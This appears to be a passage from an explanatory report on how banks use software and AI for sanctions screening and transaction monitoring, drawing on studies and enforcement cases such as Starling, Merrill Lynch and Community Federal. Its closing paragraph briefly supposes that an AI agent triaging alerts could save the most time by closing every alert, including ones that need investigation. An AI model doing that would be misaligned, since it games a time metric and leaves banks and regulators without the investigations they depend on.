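Eight other models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four developers, scored every pair from 0 to 100. Across thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced on average 92% fewer false positives and detected 11% more true matches than the best conventional method. The smaller models cut false positives by 80% and detected about as many true matches as the larger ones.

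Much of the gain in detection did not require a language model. On the raw text, the models detected 40% more matches than the average conventional method. Once the researchers had standardised abbreviations and punctuation, the lead fell to about 17%, and to 11% against a method that picks the most suitable formula for each pair. The models' advantage in false positives barely changed. Conventional methods gave "Mellat" and "Mellot" high scores whether or not the rest of the name indicated the same company.

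The models' scores also clustered near 0 and 100, so moving the threshold hardly changed the results. A bank using a conventional matcher can recover some missed matches by lowering the threshold, but lowering it won't recover a true match that one of these models has scored at 3.

The larger models took about three minutes to score 400 pairs, or 0.45 seconds a pair, while the conventional methods took about seven milliseconds for all 400. At the models' speed, comparing one customer with a list of 3,000 people, one after another, would take more than 22 minutes. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a cascade, which accepts exact matches and gives every other pair a conventional score. A score below 45 rules the pair out, a score above 98 confirms it, and only the pairs in between go to a language model. This cut the running time by 45% with almost no change in accuracy, and using the fastest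 model halved the remaining time. The researchers chose the limits of 45 and 98 using the same kind of data they then tested the cascade on, so a bank would have to find its own limits and should expect somewhat worse results. They did not estimate the cost of running the models or the value of the staff time that fewer false alarms would save.

The bigger reservation is that the test data contained no names of people, because the study was not designed to test phonetic spellings. All the entries came from ten Western countries that use the Roman alphabet, whereas the most common original languages on OFAC's lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. Half of the test pairs were true matches, but nearly all the pairs in a bank's system are not. The study makes a good case for using language models to clear false alarms about companies, but it provides little evidence on whether they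 would recognise a person's name such as Arkady Belenoff.

Models have improved since the Federal Reserve study, and some developers now use them for more than comparing spellings. *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), by the sanctions data supplier OpenSanctions, describes experiments in which models use narrative context to work out whether two entries refer to the same person. OpenSanctions writes that the experiments are already changing what it collects. Such context could help with personal names, a gap in the Federal Reserve study, but only if the bank knows enough about the customer to make the comparison.

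### A spelling the bank already had

On February 6, 2023, a person under Britain's Russia sanctions opened an account at Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland, with a genuine British passport. Compared with the official sanctions list, the name on the passport had one changed and one extra letter in the first name, one changed letter in the surname and no middle name. The letter changes were common variants in Russian-to-English spelling, but the bank's sanctions software raised no alert.

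A separate system produced an alert the next day because the bank's parent, Lloyds Banking Group, had bought a commercial list of politically exposed persons that included the passport's spelling of the name. Nobody reviewed the alert until February 20. The reviewer found that the customer had been under sanctions but wrongly concluded that Britain had lifted them, when only the EU had. The procedures did not explicitly require reviewers to pass every possible sanctions link to the specialist team. Another £75,000 reached the account before the bank restricted it on February 24.

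Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) can also impose civil penalties under strict liability. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) sets Bank of Scotland's fine at £160,000, half of what it would have been without the bank's prompt disclosure. It holds the bank responsible even though Lloyds ran compliance for the whole group. OFSI doesn't require firms to buy commercial lists, but it counted against the bank that its sanctions system didn't use the correct spelling, which the bank already had. OFSI told other firms that "Automation is not a safety net" in *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026).

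A better matching formula or a better list might have caught this customer. The government controls part of the list's quality. In July 2026 OFAC removed 84 entries, improved the identifying details in 22 others and resolved 18 sets of duplicates, according to Willkie (2026). Some of the people it removed had never had enough details on the list for effective screening. Even a perfect list would not name every blocked company, because OFAC's "50 Percent Rule" also blocks companies at least half owned by listed people, whether or not the companies are listed. A bank can find the unlisted ones only by tracing their owners.

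### Starling and the missing names

From July 20, 2017 to January 30, 2023, a wrong setting made the online bank Starling's software compare individual customers only with listed people who had British citizenship or residency. The FCA put their number at 39, out of 3,088 people on the official list. For the last seven months of that period, the software raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers.

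In March 2021 the FCA warned Starling that it was screening customers only against records of people known to live in Britain or have links to it, although the bank's own policy was to use the British, EU, UN and American lists. Starling had accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to Britain without the authorities knowing, and had given little justification for doing so. Its compliance staff did not fully review the system until January 2023.

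The review also found that Starling screened existing customers only once every 14 days, a schedule it had kept from when it was much smaller, and screened new customers only after taking them on. It did not screen some international payments, and it checked the rest with a tool designed for screening customers.

After Starling corrected the setting, it rescreened its 3.5 million active customers in two weeks and got about 48,000 alerts, roughly 14 per thousand customers. The FCA's notice records that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account. A review of nearly four million past payments took until September 2024. It produced 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments, and found some potential breaches.

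The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426 in September 2024, after a 30% settlement discount. The fine also covered the bank's opening of 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers in breach of a restriction like Monzo's, so only part of it was for the screening failure. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings and apologised.

The software never compared customers with the other 3,049 people, so even a flawless matcher or a language model would have missed them. Staff can't detect this kind of failure by reviewing alerts, because an incomplete list produces few alerts, and a bank with no sanctioned customers would also expect few.

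A bank can find the fault without advanced technology by comparing the number of entries its software has loaded with the number on the official list, and by running some listed names through the live system to see whether they raise alerts. Starling had no formal method for testing its screening and no record of any tests. Its managers also received no figures on alert volumes, so nobody could ask why a bank with millions of customers had gone seven months without an alert.

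## Finding suspicious patterns in transactions

Starling could have tested its sanctions software by searching for names on the official list. A bank can't test transaction monitoring that way, because nobody has a complete list of launderers and a criminal's payment may look exactly like anyone else's. Monitoring software therefore uses payment records to check for indirect signs, such as how much money moves through an account, how fast it leaves, and whether that activity fits what the bank knows about the customer.

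Banks look for these signs with fixed rules, anomaly detection, models trained on past cases, and graph methods that follow money between accounts. Detection is difficult with all four methods because very few customers are launderers.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Its system catches 80% of the launderers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The second column shows the results if the bank cuts that 2% to 0.5%.

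| | 2% wrongly flagged | 0.5% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Launderers flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Honest customers flagged | 19,980 | 4,995 |
| Total alerts | 20,780 | 5,795 |
| **Share of alerts that are right** | **3.8%** | **13.8%** |
| Launderers missed | 200 | 200 |

The first system correctly clears 98% of honest customers, yet more than 96% of its alerts are wrong, because honest customers outnumber launderers by 999 to 1. The share of alerts that are right is called "precision". If *p* is the share of customers who launder money, *r* the share of launderers the system catches (its "recall") and *f* the share of honest customers it flags, then precision is *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, *f* affects precision far more than *r* does. Catching all 1,000 launderers while still flagging 2% of honest customers would raise precision to only 4.8%.

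*Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, the BIS Innovation Hub's report on Project Hertha, cites estimates that as many as 95% of the alerts at many banks are false. Even a fairly good system would produce that rate if launderers were rare enough, so the figure doesn't prove that the software is bad, though people often quote it as proof. For the same reason, testing any system on data with an unusually high share of criminals will make it look more precise than it would be at a bank.

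Reducing wrong flags saves a great deal of work but does nothing about the 200 missed launderers.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule, like the earlier one about cash deposits, raises an alert when one or two totals from a customer's account pass a threshold. *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (Tariq, Kaja and Hassani, 2026) gives other examples, such as many deposits of round amounts or several payments to high-risk countries within a short time.

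Rules have lasted so long partly because an examiner can read them and an analyst can explain exactly why one raised an alert. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) describes their replacement by machine learning as more of an aspiration than a reality. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (Deprez, Vanderschueren and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 97 research papers and found that most also relied on experts' rules and hand-built measures.

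The main weakness of rules is that each one usually checks only one kind of behaviour. A customer who is slightly unusual in five ways, but under the threshold for each, raises no alert, even if that combination is rare. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by staff of the Singapore bank OCBC, makes the same criticism and adds that rules can't keep up with new criminal methods unless someone repeatedly resets them by hand.

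### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection does not require examples of crime. The bank supplies many measures of each account, and the software calculates how much the account differs from other accounts or from its own past behavior. It then ranks the accounts from most to least unusual.

One common method, the isolation forest, splits accounts into groups, choosing a measure and a cut-off at random each time, until each account is alone. An account with unusual values ends up alone after far fewer splits than an ordinary one. The software repeats this process with different random splits and averages the number needed to isolate each account.

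The furniture importer from the earlier sections normally pays three suppliers a month. If one month it sends ten times the usual amount to a company in a new country, the software will rank the payment as highly unusual. The importer may be moving criminal money, or it may have bought a bankrupt competitor's stock. Missed laundering is harder to notice than a false alarm. If a company has laundered the same amount every month since it opened its account, this month's payments will match its own past, and the software will have nothing unusual to detect.

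In Hertha, a simulation of a national payment system, anomaly detection did badly. Each method flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts. Using only the payment system's data, anomaly detection found 6% of the illicit accounts, compared with 39% for a model trained on past cases. Even for types of scheme the trained model had never encountered, the trained model found 31% and anomaly detection found 5%. The BIS Innovation Hub reports that 92–95% of the anomaly alerts were false because the software flagged anything rare. However, the simulation gave the trained model correct answers to learn from, an advantage no bank can match.

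### Learning from past cases

Supervised learning starts with past customers whom somebody has labelled, for example as "mule" or "not a mule". A money mule moves criminal money through their own account, sometimes without knowing where it came from. The software looks for combinations of measures that separate the two groups and gives each current customer a score.

Many banks use gradient-boosted trees to find suspicious patterns in transactions. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the data, such as whether the account is less than 90 days old. The software builds hundreds of small trees one after another, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. Such a model can learn that three mildly odd facts are suspicious in combination, which rules that check each fact separately would miss.

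OCBC's model uses about 280 measures, many of them calculated over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. One compares the past week's incoming money with the six-month norm. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but analysts can investigate only about 100, so the bank set a high threshold of 0.8 out of 1.

In its first month of live use, the system raised 302 alerts, and analysts confirmed 89% of them as mules, or about 269. Under the old rules, the bank had 211 alerts a month and confirmed 61%, or about 129. The new results are good, and few banks have published any from live use. But they cover one month at one bank, and the number of active mules may have differed between the two periods compared. Analysts also read the system's explanation of why a customer looked suspicious before deciding whether to confirm the alert.

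The 89% is weak evidence of how many mules the model missed. In a separate test on older data, the model caught 82% of known mules, but Zhang and colleagues could count only cases that somebody had reviewed. High precision is also easier to achieve when a model flags only the accounts it ranks as riskiest. When Hertha's model flagged the riskiest 0.2% of accounts, 5% of its flags were wrong, but about 1% of all accounts were illicit, so it missed at least four-fifths of the illicit ones. When it flagged enough accounts to catch 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of its flags were wrong.

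Google Cloud made a similar claim earlier, in 2023, when it announced that its software had found two to four times as much suspicious activity at HSBC as the bank's previous system, with at least 60% fewer alerts. Google was selling the software and HSBC was its customer, so the figures are better read as a record of what Google claimed than as an independent test.

### Following money between accounts

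The methods covered so far can represent a customer's connections only through summary figures, while a graph records the individual connections. It shows accounts as points and payments between them as links, and it can also link accounts that share an address or a payee.

A graph neural network begins with a list of numbers describing each point. It updates each point's list using the lists of the points linked to it, and repeats this several times. The output is usually a score for each account. Two accounts that share an address are both linked to that address, so after two rounds, information about one account can affect the other's score.

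Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, tested this on data released by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, an offshoot of India's central bank. They describe the data as covering five years of retail banking activity. They used 94,063 accounts, of which investigators had confirmed 2.6% as mules. They trained the models on 70% of these accounts, set the thresholds with another 15%, and tested the models on the rest.

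| Result on 14,110 test accounts, including 373 mules | Graph network | LightGBM (trees) | XGBoost (trees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mules found at the chosen threshold | 337 | 222 | 236 |
| False alarms at that threshold | 68 | 58 | 88 |
| Mules among the 100 highest scores | 92 | 98 | 99 |
| Mules among the 500 highest scores | 340 | 282 | 281 |

The graph network found far more mules overall, but a team that could investigate only 100 accounts would have done slightly better with either tree model.

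The graph network's 83% precision depends on mules making up 2.6% of the accounts. If it made errors at the same rates in the invented bank, where one customer in 1,000 is guilty, it would find about 903 launderers and flag about 4,950 honest customers, so only about 15% of its alerts would be right.

The researchers gave the tree models no information about neighbouring accounts, so the comparison doesn't show that a bank needs a neural network. Ahmad and Deodhar themselves cite earlier work in which tree models with simple summaries of neighbouring accounts matched specialised graph detectors on ten datasets. At OCBC, 47 of the tree model's measures describe a customer's connections. Deprez and colleagues also found that network information improves detection, but they urge caution with graph neural networks, whose results depend on the shape of the network and how rare the crimes are.

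The Indian test has another weakness. To prevent the models from learning from the investigation, the researchers cut off each mule's history the day before the bank flagged it. Honest accounts have no such date, so the researchers used the day before each account's last transaction. The graph network uses the age of each transaction relative to the cut-off, so it may have learned to tell the two groups apart partly from how the researchers chose the dates. They recommend choosing a date that doesn't depend on the account's own activity.

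Graph methods can also work without labels. Tariq and two colleagues, from the Dutch bank ING, the payment company Adyen and Eindhoven University of Technology, build a small group around each account from its strongest links. A link's strength is the share of the sender's outgoing money that goes to the recipient, plus the share of the recipient's incoming money that comes from the sender. Suppose an account sends $9,000 of its $10,000 in outgoing payments to a busy company that receives $1,000,000. The link's strength is 0.9 + 0.009, or 0.909. The link still stands out when money is routed through a busy account, because the first share stays large.

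An isolation forest then ranks the groups by how unusual they are. Analysts receive the whole group, which gives them more information than a single account would.

The typical error of graph methods is guilt by association, which Tariq and colleagues warn against. A student whose hall of residence address is shared with a money mule may get a higher score without having done anything unusual.

### What the labels record

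A model trained on past cases can only be as good as its labels, and very few labels come from a court. In most studies, a "guilty" label means the firm filed a suspicious activity report. OCBC had somewhat firmer evidence for some customers, because the police had ordered it to seize their funds, but a seizure order is also based on suspicion.

In *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026) studied claims at the Norwegian insurer Fremtind, where launderers insure property of criminal origin and then claim for it. Their data included 148 claims that Fremtind had refused and reported as suspected laundering. According to public court records, none of these had led to a prosecution for money laundering.

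The evidence behind the labels varied widely, even between two cases that the model treats as equally certain. In one, the electronics of a damaged sports car matched a vehicle reported stolen abroad. In the other, the insurer inferred from tax and debt records that a customer could not have afforded the goods they claimed for, and the investigator decided not to ask for bank statements.

The best version of the model, which learned from fraud investigations as well as laundering cases, placed about 65% of the reported claims among the riskiest 2–6% of all claims, compared with about 4% for a random ranking. A version that learned only from the laundering cases placed 53% there. These two results measure how well the model predicts what Fremtind's investigators would report, not how much laundering it finds. Such predictions are still useful to an insurer that wants to check a claim before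 paying it.

"Innocent" labels are weaker still, because usually nobody has investigated the case. Fremtind settles 99.9% of claims without an investigation and treats them as legitimate. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Swiss institute IDSIA and the bank UBS, makes the same point about transactions that banks have labelled as not suspicious. Ahmad and Deodhar acknowledge that a model trained on data containing an undetected mule ring learns to treat such behaviour as normal.

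*KONTOGRAPH* (2026) simulates a payment system in which only 14.5% of criminal payments receive a confirmed label. The rate for the more evasive schemes is about half that for standard ones. A model that counted all unlabeled payments as innocent would learn from nearly six times as many mislabeled criminal payments as correctly labeled ones.

The errors can also reinforce themselves. If old rules mainly flagged cash deposits, most of the confirmed cases will involve cash. A model trained on those cases will flag more cash customers, analysts will confirm some of them, and the next version will be trained on those cases too. Some of OCBC's measures are based on earlier suspicion, such as the number of police orders a customer has received and their payments to people the bank has reported. These are sensible clues about known networks, but they don't help detect a network that nobody has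 noticed.

A bank could break the cycle by investigating customers at random. But if one customer in 1,000 is a launderer, a sample of 5,000 would contain only about five, and the analysts might not recognise them.

### When behaviour or data changes

Even a model trained on good labels gets worse over time, a problem known as drift. Criminals change their methods once banks start to catch them. Honest customers change their behavior too. For instance, when a new payment app makes many small transfers normal, false alerts increase.

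Investigators' habits can also change. Fremtind's staff used one of the codes for suspected fraud increasingly often over the years studied. A model might have learned to recognise the later years instead of the fraud, so Goldar and colleagues balanced the data by removing some legitimate claims from periods with few investigations.

A test shows how a model copes with change only if the model trains on earlier data and predicts later events. OCBC and the Norwegian researchers tested their models this way. The Indian study divided accounts at random within the same five years, so its results are little guide to how the model would perform the following year. Banks normally deal with change by retraining their models on recent cases, which works only if somebody has caught the new kind of scheme. A bank may notice that false positives are rising because a smaller share of alerts is confirmed,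 but it gets no such warning when its model misses more launderers.

Missing data can do more damage than drift, and no choice of model will prevent it. OCBC's software replaces missing numbers with zero, on the assumption that a customer without transaction records made no transactions. That assumption fails if the system for international transfers stops sending its data. A customer who moved $500,000 abroad will then appear to have sent nothing, and a rule about foreign transfers can't raise an alert. TD Bank and UBS both left large groups of transactions unmonitored.

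The remedy is similar to the one for Starling's incomplete sanctions list. Each day, the bank can compare the number and value of transactions in its payment systems with the totals for transactions that reached the monitoring software.

### Results on simulated data

Most academic studies use invented transactions, because banks rarely release customers' records or the outcomes of investigations. Tariq and his colleagues had access to data from some of Europe's largest banks but published results only on open datasets, citing the risks of revealing real laundering cases.

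One popular source of transaction data is a simulator from IBM. According to *TransXion* (2026), it models both legitimate and criminal participants and labels all the laundering. The version that Multerer and colleagues used contains about 5.1 million transactions, of which roughly 0.1% are labeled as laundering. Simulated data is useful because, unlike with a bank's records, researchers know who all the criminals are and can count the ones a system misses.

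The drawback is that somebody had to decide how the criminals would behave. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) warns that adding particular laundering patterns to a dataset afterwards can bias the results. *KONTOGRAPH* warns that its simulated crimes may be easier than real crimes to separate from honest payments, because the same author wrote the simulator and the detector. Its final test contained only 44 confirmed criminal payments.

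Simulators leave out other difficulties. *AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), a project by AI Sweden and the banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, found that existing datasets often ignore uncertain labels, criminals who adapt, and the fact that each bank has only part of the data. The IBM data that Multerer and colleagues used covers just 18 days, too short to show a customer's behaviour changing over several months.

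Deprez and colleagues tested various methods on two public datasets and concluded that simulated data can give overly optimistic results. Simulations are still useful for comparing methods under the same conditions, but a detection rate measured on simulated data does not predict what a bank would catch.

### What one bank cannot see

Even with perfect labels and complete data, a bank has full records only of its own customers, a gap that FinCEN acknowledged in 1996. Suppose a fraud victim at Bank A sends money to an account at Bank B, whose owner passes it to accounts at Banks C and D. Bank B has a record of one payment in and two out, while Bank C has a record of one payment in and doesn't know that the money came from a fraud.

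The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, has run two projects on this problem, both with simulated data. Its Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) compared monitoring by single institutions with monitoring across one country and across several. Rules applied to a single institution's data detected at most 25% of launderers. Machine-learning models that were also limited to one institution's data detected more than twice as many, and a graph neural network using data from several countries detected about 80%.

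Compared with rules at single institutions, most of the trained models also produced about 40% fewer false positives with one institution's data and about 75% fewer with a national view. But the project assumed that laundering patterns stay the same over time, so the models were not tested against criminals who adapt to them.

Aurora also tested ways to combine data without exposing customers. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, but it made the transaction data too large, so the researchers encrypted personal details this way and added random noise to the transactions instead. They also tried federated learning, in which each bank trains a shared model on its own records and passes on only the changes to the model. In the simulation, these arrangements detected up to three times as many launderers as rules applied at single institutions. Tariq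 and colleagues consider such privacy techniques too immature for large-scale use by banks. The BIS Innovation Hub has moved on to a second phase of Aurora.

*Project Hertha* (2025), by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, produced a much smaller gain. It simulated 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, with 308 million transactions over a year and 2,000 laundering schemes. The banks had full records of their own customers. The payment system had data on all payments between the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded account identifiers.

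| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Aurora's and Hertha's detection rates aren't directly comparable because the projects simulated different crimes, gave the monitors different data and used different baselines. Aurora's most striking figures compare advanced models using pooled data with simple rules at one institution, so they combine the benefits of better software and data sharing. Hertha gave the banks and the payment system the same type of model, so it is a better guide to what a payment system's limited data would add for a bank that already has good software. That data added about five percentage points overall. The gain was larger for complex schemes spread over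 many banks, and detection accuracy doubled for some of these. Hertha included no business accounts, so its results don't show how much pooling would help with shell companies.

Hertha's design left each bank's responsibilities unchanged. The payment system would send the bank a risk score, and the bank would compare it with what it knew about the customer and decide whether to investigate. The bank would then tell the operator the outcome so that the operator could retrain the model. In the United States, such a score could make it harder for a bank to defend a missed report, because the warning might help give the bank "reason to suspect" the customer.

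## Deciding which alerts a person investigates

Monitoring systems can produce far more alerts than staff can investigate, so banks often use a second layer of software to filter them. This software groups related alerts, scores the groups, sends some to an investigator and closes the rest. When it closes an alert, the bank has in effect decided that nothing suspicious happened, even though no employee looked at the alert.

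Banks already commonly use AI to help decide which alerts a person investigates. Hong Kong's banking regulator found that many banks had adopted AI monitoring mainly to cope with false positives, and that the software's preliminary assessment replaces the initial reviews staff used to do (HKMA, 2024).

### How an alert becomes a case

Grouping alerts by customer lets weak signs add up. Suppose a bank gives each alert points and opens a case when a customer's total reaches 20. In January, the furniture importer sends a large transfer to a new country, which adds 8 points. In June, it makes several payments in round amounts, which add 6. The following March, it deposits cash in amounts just under $10,000, which adds another 7. The total is now 21, so an investigator gets the case and sees all three alerts together.

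Now suppose that alerts expire after 13 months. By March the alert for the January transfer has expired, so the score is 13 and nobody investigates, even though the bank has noticed all three signs. A customer whose alerts are far enough apart can stay below the threshold indefinitely.

A bank can also limit the number of cases directly, by capping it at what its staff can handle. An alert that staff would investigate in a quiet week may then go uninvestigated in a busy one, even though the customer did the same thing.

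### Merrill Lynch and the score of 20

Merrill Lynch, a brokerage owned by Bank of America, relied on its parent's Event Processor system, which had a fixed threshold and an expiry date. The fullest public description is in *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2026), a settled order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

Event Processor collected alerts from automated monitoring and referrals from employees, combined them into "Event Groups" and gave each group a risk score. Groups that scored 20 or more became cases. The rest waited, and their scores could rise if related events arrived. After 13 months, the old events in a waiting group "retired" without an investigation, and any newer ones formed a new group.

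Bank of America and Merrill regularly investigated samples of the groups below 20 to estimate their SAR yield, the share that would lead to a suspicious activity report. From at least April 2020, these samples showed that some groups below 20 had high yields, sometimes higher than those of groups the system was sending to investigators. The companies did not change the threshold until December 2023.

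The uninvestigated groups covered hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions. Some involved cash deposits that appeared to be structured or transfers with no apparent purpose, and some involved customers named in earlier SARs. When the companies reviewed the old groups, Merrill filed many reports.

The SEC censured Merrill and fined it $7.5 million, separately from the much larger penalties against Bank of America. Merrill neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. The settlement was its third with the SEC since 2017 over unfiled SARs. Using its parent's software didn't help Merrill's defence, because it remained fully legally responsible for its own reporting.

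Event Processor worked as its owners had configured it, and the staff who tested it found the problem. The companies failed by not changing the threshold once they had the results.

### Testing what the system ignores

Below-threshold testing is the best way to find out what a scoring system misses. The bank takes a random sample of the groups it would have ignored, investigates them as cases, and counts how many it should report.

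Suppose a bank ignores 90,000 groups in a year. It investigates 500 of them at random and finds 15 that it should report, a yield of 3%. If the other groups are similar, the bank has missed about 0.03 × 90,000, or 2,700 reports.

Another sample of 500 might have contained 10 reportable groups or 20, so the bank also needs a margin of error. The usual formula for a 95% range is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the yield and *n* the sample size. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 500), or about 1.5 percentage points. The true yield is therefore probably between 1.5% and 4.5%, or about 1,350 to 4,050 missed reports. Even 1,350 is far too many for the bank to dismiss as a few unlucky cases. Halving the margin would take four times as many investigations.

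The average can hide the most useful result. Suppose 40 of the 500 groups involved customers named in an earlier SAR, and investigators find something reportable in 10% of cases above the line.

| Ignored groups | Sampled | Reportable | SAR yield | Estimated number in the 90,000 | Estimated missed reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer named in an earlier SAR | 40 | 10 | 25% | 7,200 | 1,800 |
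| All other customers | 460 | 5 | 1.1% | 82,800 | 900 |
| **Total** | **500** | **15** | **3%** | **90,000** | **2,700** |

If each investigation takes an hour, the bank would need 90,000 hours to investigate everything it ignored, or about 33 hours per report. Investigating the 7,200 groups in the first row would yield a report every four hours, compared with one every ten hours for the cases investigators already receive. So the bank has ranked its work badly, and could find more crime with the same staff by replacing some of the cases above the threshold with these groups. Lowering the threshold for everyone would be a worse solution, because it would also bring in many groups that produce no report.

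The test covers only customers who triggered at least one alert, so it can't find a launderer who never triggered one. It also measures what the bank's investigators would report, which depends on their skill and standards. An investigator who expects low-scoring groups to be harmless may look less carefully, but a bank can reduce this effect by mixing the sample into the ordinary queue without showing the scores.

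### When a test creates a reason to suspect

These results also matter legally, because the duty to report covers what a bank has "reason to suspect" as well as what it knows. The duty clearly applies to the 15 groups in the sample, because an investigator has read them and found them suspicious. It is harder to say whether it applies to the other 2,685 or so, because the bank has good evidence that they exist but doesn't know which customers they involve.

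The SEC treated that evidence as enough in Merrill's case. It found that because of the sampling, Merrill "knew, suspected or had reason to suspect" that investigating certain groups below 20 would lead to SARs. Merrill could therefore no longer rely on not having investigated them.

A respectable argument against this reading is that the rule concerns suspicion about a transaction, and a 3% yield means that 97 of every 100 ignored groups are not reportable. Knowing that a few groups are reportable doesn't give the firm reason to suspect any particular one. Because Merrill settled, no court has had to decide how far statistical evidence can support suspicion. The SEC's position is easier to defend where an identifiable type of group has a yield as high as the yield above the line, since the firm already regards that level of risk as worth investigating. It is much harder to defend for the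 82,800 groups in the second row of the table.

If any yield above zero created liability, every threshold would be illegal, because a large enough sample would nearly always turn up something suspicious. The SEC did not set an acceptable yield, so a firm has to choose its own threshold, record its reasons and be ready to change it when a test goes badly.

The rule also seems to give firms a reason not to test, since a firm without test results has less evidence against it. But a bank has a separate duty to test its program independently, and Starling was fined even though it had no formal tests.

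Merrill's case had a precedent at U.S. Bank, which capped the number of alerts its monitoring system could generate. Management did so to justify hiring fewer investigators, according to Steptoe's *FinCEN Penalizes Compliance Officer for Anti-Money Laundering Failures*. Staff ran below-threshold tests from 2007 until April 2012 to see what the caps were suppressing. FinCEN (2018) found that the bank had willfully violated its program and reporting duties, and it announced a $185 million penalty. Two years later, Bank of America and Merrill still had not changed their own threshold, though they must have had ample warning of the consequences.

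### Alerts that software closed at Community Federal

Community Federal Savings Bank, in New York, is a sponsor bank, a licensed bank through which fintech companies offer accounts or payments. Its partners include Wise and Crypto.com. It had about $866 million in assets at the end of 2025, and its payment business had grown quickly since 2020.

The OCC's *In the Matter of Community Federal Savings Bank*, a consent order signed in April 2026 and announced in May, describes failures in how the bank generated alerts and how it triaged them. The bank had not adequately adjusted its alert filters and thresholds for its growth, international business or riskier products. An automated triage system then sorted the alerts, but faults in its "logic, data, and methodology" caused it to close some that it should have escalated. As a result, the OCC found, the system "auto-closed a very high percentage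 of all ingested alerts".

Two faulty filters in a row can miss more customers than a test of either one would show. Suppose 100 customers are doing something reportable. If badly tuned thresholds catch 50 of them and the triage system then closes 60% of those alerts, investigators see only 20. A bank that tested only the triage system would count 30 missed customers and overlook the 50 that the thresholds missed.

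A high rate of auto-closing can be correct. If 95% of a bank's alerts are false, perfect triage software would close 95% of them. The OCC didn't publish the percentage of alerts auto-closed at Community Federal or estimate how many of the closures were mistakes. Banking Dive reported that the system had closed a very high percentage of the alerts that needed escalating, which is a more serious finding than the one in the order.

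The bank would have had difficulty noticing the mistakes. The OCC found that the bank didn't understand what some of its payment customers did or why they were moving money, so it had little basis for deciding which alerts had innocent explanations. Its internal auditor also hadn't effectively tested the high-risk parts of the program.

Community Federal neither admitted nor denied the findings. It must now hire an outside consultant for a look-back, a review of past activity to find reports the bank should have filed. The consultant will also examine transactions the system closed automatically, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*. If the bank rejects any of the consultant's recommendations to file, the consultant must list them with the bank's reasons. The order imposed no fine, and the bank told American Banker it had been investing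 in its systems since mid-2024.

Neither the SEC nor the OCC described the software in these cases as AI, and Event Processor may have been no more than a scoring formula. The lesson still applies to AI because the failures did not depend on how the software calculated its scores. A machine-learning model or an AI agent also needs complete data, a cutoff score below which nobody investigates, and people who test that cutoff and act on the results. AI makes their work more important, because staff can read a formula and spot a bad weight but may learn how a complex model behaves only by sampling its decisions.

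In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proposes that a bank automate a type of fraud decision only where recent audits of randomly chosen cases support it, and leave everything else to an analyst. The audits have to be recent because fraud changes, so permission to automate lapses unless the bank keeps sampling. In tests on three public datasets, with simulated audits and no allowance for change over time, the method automated between 67% and 84% of decisions. Total review work was still between 24% and 46%, more than the share of decisions left to analysts, presumably because the audits take time too. A business case that counts every automated decision as work saved will therefore overestimate the savings.

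### AI agents as investigators

Event Processor could add up points but couldn't look anything up. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as searches of the customer's file, payment records and the news. It chooses what to look up, using each result to decide on the next search. It then recommends escalating or closing the alert and writes out its reasons. Some agents also draft the suspicious activity report.

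First National Bank of Omaha uses two such agents, one for enhanced due diligence and one for sanctions alerts. Their supplier, Nasdaq Verafin, reports in its case study *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage* that they halved the time staff spend on this work. The bank gave Crosman (2026) a similar figure for researching alerts, published in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*.

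In May 2026 the bank technology company FIS and the AI developer Anthropic announced an agent that gathers evidence from a bank's systems, compares it with known laundering patterns and highlights riskier cases. *Anthropic and FIS to launch Financial Crimes AI Agent* (O'Donoghue, 2026) names BMO and Amalgamated Bank among the first users. According to *FIS and Anthropic take aim at banks' AML burden* (Rolfe), the companies expect the agent to cut investigations from hours to minutes, with human compliance teams responsible for the final decisions.

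Banks in Hong Kong tested generative AI in a trial run by the regulator. The AI cut the time needed to prepare suspicious transaction reports by 30% to 80%, according to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*. The banks also tested ways to limit hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts (HKMA, 2025).

All these figures measure time. A bank also needs to know how often the agent is right, especially when it recommends closing an alert, because an agent would save the most time by closing every alert, including those that need investigation.

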